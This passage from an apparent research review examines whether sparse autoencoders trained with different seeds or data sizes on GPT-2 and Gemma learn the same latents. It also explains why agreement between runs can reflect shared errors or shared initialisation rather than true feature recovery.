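Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. Switching off unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

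Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces. The latents may lie along different axes of the same subspace in each run, as could happen with the two features rotated by 45 degrees. Some of the overlap would occur by chance, since these subspaces cover roughly 60% of the embedding's dimensions. Even if this explanation is right, only the subspace would be consistent across runs, and a researcher looking for one variable in it would still get a different mixture from every run.

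### Does more data make the runs agree?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of embeddings with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma 2 2B that counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's definition.

| Embeddings used | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
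|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Agreement rose steadily with more data, but the benchmark scores hardly improved. Sparse probing scores were already close to the reference's at 5 million embeddings, and interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. An autoencoder can therefore do about as well as the reference on these benchmarks while sharing only 2% of its latents.

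The cause of the rise is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each embedding once. Five million embeddings fill only about 2,400 batches at their batch size of 2,048, compared with 244,000 for the reference. Training on the smaller samples may therefore also have been much shorter, which by itself reduces agreement.

The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, both latents have the same index, such as 2782. This would be very unlikely for independent runs, since each autoencoder has at least 16,384 latents. The percentages may therefore overstate how well independent runs would agree. There is also no second reference run, so we can't tell what share would count as complete agreement.

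Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on smaller and larger samples end up with the same latents as the data grow. But the proof assumes that all optimal dictionaries contain the same latents, which is the identifiability one would want to establish.

### Why agreement does not prove recovery

Two runs can agree because they make the same mistake. In the earlier parent and child feature example, a sparsity penalty favours the absorbed dictionary in every run. Two runs that both find it have an MCC of 1 with each other, but only about 0.85 with the true features. More seeds or more data would only make the runs agree more closely on the wrong dictionary. An L0 that is too low can also cause a shared error.

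In simulations, Song and colleagues found that the MCC between runs tracked the MCC with the truth, and they describe the first as a practical lower bound on the second. The absorption example shows that this bound doesn't always hold. Their simulations had no child features that depend on a parent, so they did not test the case where runs are most likely to share an error.

Low agreement between runs can also understate recovery. When Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 features, the autoencoders had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with one another. With twice as many latents as features, runs can each recover nearly all the features and still differ in how they use the remaining latents.

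Autoencoders can also agree because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers. This is plausible because, in one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, many decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their random start after 10% of training. If two directions both keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same start, and what they learned is otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.64, not far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

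*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that switching off either latent of a matched pair should change the model's output in the same way. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that met this requirement rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The test can expose latents that look alike but act differently, though two copies of the same absorbed latent would pass it. Agreement between designs with different weaknesses would be better evidence than agreement between seeds. Matryoshka autoencoders are prone to hedging and wide standard ones to absorption, so a latent that both learn is less likely to result from either error.
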